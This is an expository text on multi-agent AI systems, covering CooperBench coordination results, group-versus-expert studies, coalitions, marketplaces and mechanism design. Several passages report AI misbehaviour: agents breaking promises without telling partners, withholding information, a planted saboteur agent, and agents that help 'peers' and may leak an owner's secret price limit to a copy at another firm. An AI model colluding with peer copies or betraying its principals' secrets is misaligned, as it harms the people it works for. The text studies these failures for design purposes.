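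### Two programmers and one program

Many programming jobs fall between these extremes, because the pieces are separate but have to fit together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of two agents a feature to add to the same open-source program. The two features were compatible but usually required changes to the same code. Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the program, but could message the other. The pair succeeded if the merged program passed the tests for both features.

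Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of the 652 tasks, roughly half as often as one agent writing both features. On a sample of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent as much as a fifth of their steps on messages. Messages helped them avoid conflicting edits, which occurred in 29.4% of pairs when an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 51.5% otherwise. But messages did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case the agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit, but never discussed what values their code should use.

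Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find their causes. In 42% of them, an agent had explained what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it had not been told. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, and in the remaining 26%, communication broke down, for example because an agent didn't answer a question.

These agents broke promises, but they fit the description of a team that is bad at keeping track of its own work. Members of a coalition defect when they gain by it, whereas these agents gained nothing by leaving out code they had promised and had no other offer to take up. Under a joint commitment, an agent that stops doing its part has to tell its partner, and these agents often didn't.

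A lead can compensate for this. CooperBench (2026) reports on a later run with a GPT-5.5 system, in which two equal partners with shared version control succeeded 51% of the time, one agent 56%, and a lead and a member with a common task list and notes 61%. The lead wrote one feature, then merged in the other and tested the result. Nearly a third of the pairs of equal partners handed in identical code with one feature missing, because each partner had copied the other's version.

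The task list and the notes seem to matter a great deal. In a smaller test, the lead and member succeeded in 31 of 50 tasks when they had both, 20 of 48 without the list, and 15 of 46 without the notes. The lead took about two more minutes after the member had finished, so the median task took longer than with a single agent.

Another approach is to give equal partners rules they cannot ignore. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents propose rules after something goes wrong. A rule might, for instance, forbid merging a change to a shared interface without a review and up-to-date tests. Once the agents approve a rule, the program that runs them enforces it. On 47 tasks from CooperBench with Claude Opus 4.6, one agent succeeded on 26, two ordinary partners on 13, and two partners in the new system on 28.

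The difference between 26 and 28 is too small to mean much, but the rise from 13 to 28 is substantial. The researchers were testing their own system, which also changed how agents chose their next action, so the rules may not account for all of the rise. Du and colleagues also judged 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks to be broken. Broken tasks would lower all scores in the original study, but would not make pairs do worse than single agents.

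### Groups that do worse than their best member

A group can have a common aim and all the information it needs, and still give the wrong answer because it doesn't listen to the right member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one problem they ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and one agent had NASA's reasoning. The group's ranking had 79% more error than the expert's, and 82% more when the researchers told the group which agent was the expert.

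The transcripts suggest that compromise is the reason. In one, the expert explained that a heating unit was not very important because the crew was on the sunlit side of the Moon and had temperature control in their suits. Another agent praised the argument but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Larger groups lost even more of the expert's knowledge this way.

One benefit of compromise was that an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage. Minsky's cross-exclusion, in which the strongest part suppresses the others, would let an expert decide everything, but it would also let a confident saboteur do so.

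The models in these experiments were small and fairly old. Pappu and colleagues also tested groups of stronger models on five sets of exam-style questions and reported that the groups fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their expert. The expert here was whichever model was right on each question, not one fixed model. Compared with their best single member, the groups were 10.5 percentage points behind on one set of mathematics problems and at most 2 points behind on the other four sets. With 100 questions in each set, a gap of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

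When the groups were told which model was best for each question, they beat the best single model on four of the five sets. That information came from the researchers' answer key, so an ordinary operator could not supply it. Still, the result implies that these stronger groups could use an expert once it was identified.

### Robots and game players with one reward

Agents trained on a single reward, such as the delivery robots described earlier, are the clearest case of a team. A robot that has learned only to drive and deliver could not recognise an outside offer. The team model predicts that the robot will accept a worse route if it has learned that doing so gets more parcels delivered.

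The usual failures, idle agents and agents stuck in one role, come from poor information rather than self-interest. Horling and Lesser point out that agents that explicitly represent their shared goals and plans can work out what to do in an unexpected situation, while others rely on assumptions that may no longer hold. They cite a system Jennings built to manage an electricity network. Its diagnostic agents wasted effort because they did not always pass on useful findings, and they did much better once they had an explicit description of their shared tasks and of how to cooperate.

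A trained network usually has no such description for an engineer to read or edit. When its partner breaks down, the network will respond sensibly only if something similar happened in training. The remedy is to train it with many different partners and breakdowns.

In a match between two such teams, the team model fits each side separately. The two sides have opposite payoffs, so they have nothing to bargain over. If players earned a personal bonus for scoring, their side would be partly a coalition.

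### Agents with different owners

Suppose three delivery firms let their agents share trucks. Each firm checks its own costs, so if its agent kept accepting losses to benefit the other two firms, the firm would soon change the agent's instructions. This is a coalition, and as in the earlier example with an empty core, it may split up even though sharing all the trucks would save the most money.

Better communication may not help here and may do harm. A firm that learns another has no alternative partner can ask for a larger share. A long contract works better because firms, unlike the parts of a mind, can ask a court to enforce it.

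A firm's payoff is clear, but its agent may not pursue it reliably. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Two of Anthropic's small models cooperated about 40% of the time, and four of its largest about 70%. From one generation to the next, some developers' models became more cooperative and others less. A firm that replaces its model may therefore start bargaining differently, even with the same instructions.

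Coalition theory describes what the firms have reason to do. Predicting what their agents will do also requires testing the specific AI models behind them, preferably in negotiations where an agent could lose real money for its owner.

### An open marketplace

In an open agent society, such as an online marketplace, nobody knows in advance who will take part or what they want. Members may include teams, lone traders and a few cheats. The designer can choose the rules but not the members' motives.

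Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied this problem in the 1990s in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*. Researchers still cite the paper in work on groups of AI agents, including *A Society of Researchers* (2026). Its main example is traffic laws for robots moving on a square grid. One law requires every robot to keep moving and sets the direction of travel on every square so that the squares form a single loop. The robots then never collide, regardless of who programmed them or where they are going.

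The law is safe but slow. On a 10 by 10 grid, the loop has 100 squares, so a robot has to travel 99 steps to reach the square just behind it. Shoham and Tennenholtz also designed a more complicated law that allows much shorter trips, and showed that finding a good law can be very hard in general.

A traffic law of this kind needs little enforcement, because a robot that stops or turns back is likely to be hit. Many rules of trade need more, because a trader can profit by breaking them. Suppose a seller makes 2 on an honest sale and 7 if it takes the money and sends nothing. It gains 5 by cheating, and the buyer bears the loss.

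Reputation can change this calculation. If the marketplace publishes each seller's record and buyers refuse a cheat's next ten offers, a seller that cheats gives up 20 to gain 5. But if it can register under a new name for a fee of 1, and buyers trust newcomers, it still gains 4 each time it cheats. Software agents are easy to copy and rename, so their marketplace has to make new identities expensive or require a deposit from newcomers.

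Evans and colleagues propose relying less on knowing who an agent is. They compare future agent institutions to a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles that different people can fill. A marketplace can apply this idea by holding every buyer's payment until the goods arrive, whoever the seller is. This works for anything the marketplace can check on delivery, but a buyer who wants to know whether a report will still look accurate next year needs the seller's track record.

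In experiments by Du and colleagues, agents did better when the system enforced rules than when they only received the rules as text. The researchers gave new agents, with no memory of earlier work, a programming project and rules that other agents had developed. The agents passed 25.4% of tests without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when the system also enforced them. The gain from enforcement could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16 percentage points. All these agents were working on the same project, and written rules alone would probably have less effect among competitors who could profit by ignoring them.

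Rules also matter when nobody cheats. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which some language-model agents bought services for customers and others sold them for businesses. Under ideal search conditions, the top models came close to the best possible result for customers. But all the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer.

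Sellers in such a market would have good reason to invest in speed instead of quality. A marketplace could remove much of the advantage of being fast by collecting offers for a minute and then showing them all together in random order. That rule would work whether or not the sellers were selfish, which helps a lot when the designer doesn't know.

### A coalition of teams

Real systems often combine these arrangements. Suppose a bank and a software firm develop a payment app together, and each uses a team of agents. The bank's tester helps the bank's coder without payment, but the software firm's agents may charge the bank for a repair that any of them would do free for a colleague.

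Horling and Lesser's account of coalitions fits this case well. Outsiders can treat a coalition as a single unit, one coalition can contain another, and a lead agent can make commitments for its group. The bank's lead agent would therefore negotiate with the software firm's lead agent, and the tester would not make promises to the other firm on its own.

This works only if the agents can tell which other agents are on their team. If both firms use copies of the same model, an agent may treat a copy at the other firm as a colleague and reveal the highest price its owner would pay. The risk is real, since METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were generally inclined to help their "peers". A firm could test for this by giving its agent a secret price limit and having another copy of the model ask for the limit.

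The boundary can also move during a job. Horling and Lesser describe the contract net, in which an agent announces a task, compares bids and chooses a contractor, which may subcontract parts of the task in the same way. A job that starts inside a team can end with an outside firm. Even when all the agents are cooperative, a contractor that could have used another agent may hire the only specialist that can do someone else's task.

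### Designing for the wrong model

The most common mistake is probably to design for a team when the members have private payoffs. Suppose two firms' agents share a dispatcher, which assigns each pickup to the agent that reports the lower cost and doesn't pay that agent for the job. A pickup would cost the first agent 4 and the second 6. If the first agent were a team member, it would report 4 and do the job. An agent that serves only its own firm would report 7 to avoid the job, so the second agent would do it and the two firms together would spend 2 more than necessary.

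More communication would not help, because both agents already know their costs. The dispatcher could instead charge the customer whatever the losing agent reported and pay that amount to the winner. The first agent can then report its true cost of 4, receive 6 and gain 2. Any report below 6 would earn it the same payment, and a report above 6 would lose it the job. The second agent could win only by reporting less than 4, and would then receive 4 for a job that costs it 6. Both agents therefore do best by reporting their true costs, unless they collude. If the second reports 20, the first receives 20, and they can share the extra money.

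Telling agents to act as a team does not always make them one. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), language-model agents were told to maximise the group's revenue, and passing on information neither raised nor lowered their own payoffs. Several widely used models withheld it anyway. When the system passed the information on automatically, the same models did nearly as well as possible, so they had understood the task. They cooperated more when the sender received a small bonus.

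The opposite mistake is to build a market for agents that already share a goal. If a company auctions every pickup among its own robots, the bidding takes time and the payments only move money around within the company. If the company then trains each robot on its own earnings, it gives the robots the private payoffs that auctions are used to manage.

Workers that know only their own piece of a job, like many in Shen and colleagues' organisations, are also likely to be too loyal to the operator. An operator who wants objections has to give at least one agent knowledge of the whole job and the power to stop it.

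| System | Best-fitting model | Reason | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reasoning model | A loose society of mind, or simply one agent | The voices share one network and have no payoffs of their own | Every later step repeats an early mistake |
| Orchestrator with copies of one model | Society of mind if workers know only their own piece, team if they know its purpose | Workers have goals, but no private payoffs and no way to leave | Workers duplicate searches, or nobody passes on what the lead needs |
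| Robots or game players with one reward | Team | Each member does best when the group does best | Members stay idle or keep to a role the group no longer needs |
| Agents with different owners | Coalition | Each owner counts its own gains and can withdraw | Members hide their costs or split up over shares |
| Open marketplace | Open agent society, with coalitions and teams inside it | Members come and go, and only the rules are common to all | Cheats return under new names, or the rules reward speed instead of quality |
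| Firms that each field a team | Coalition between firms, team within each | Payoffs differ between firms but not within them | An agent treats the other firm's agents as its own team |
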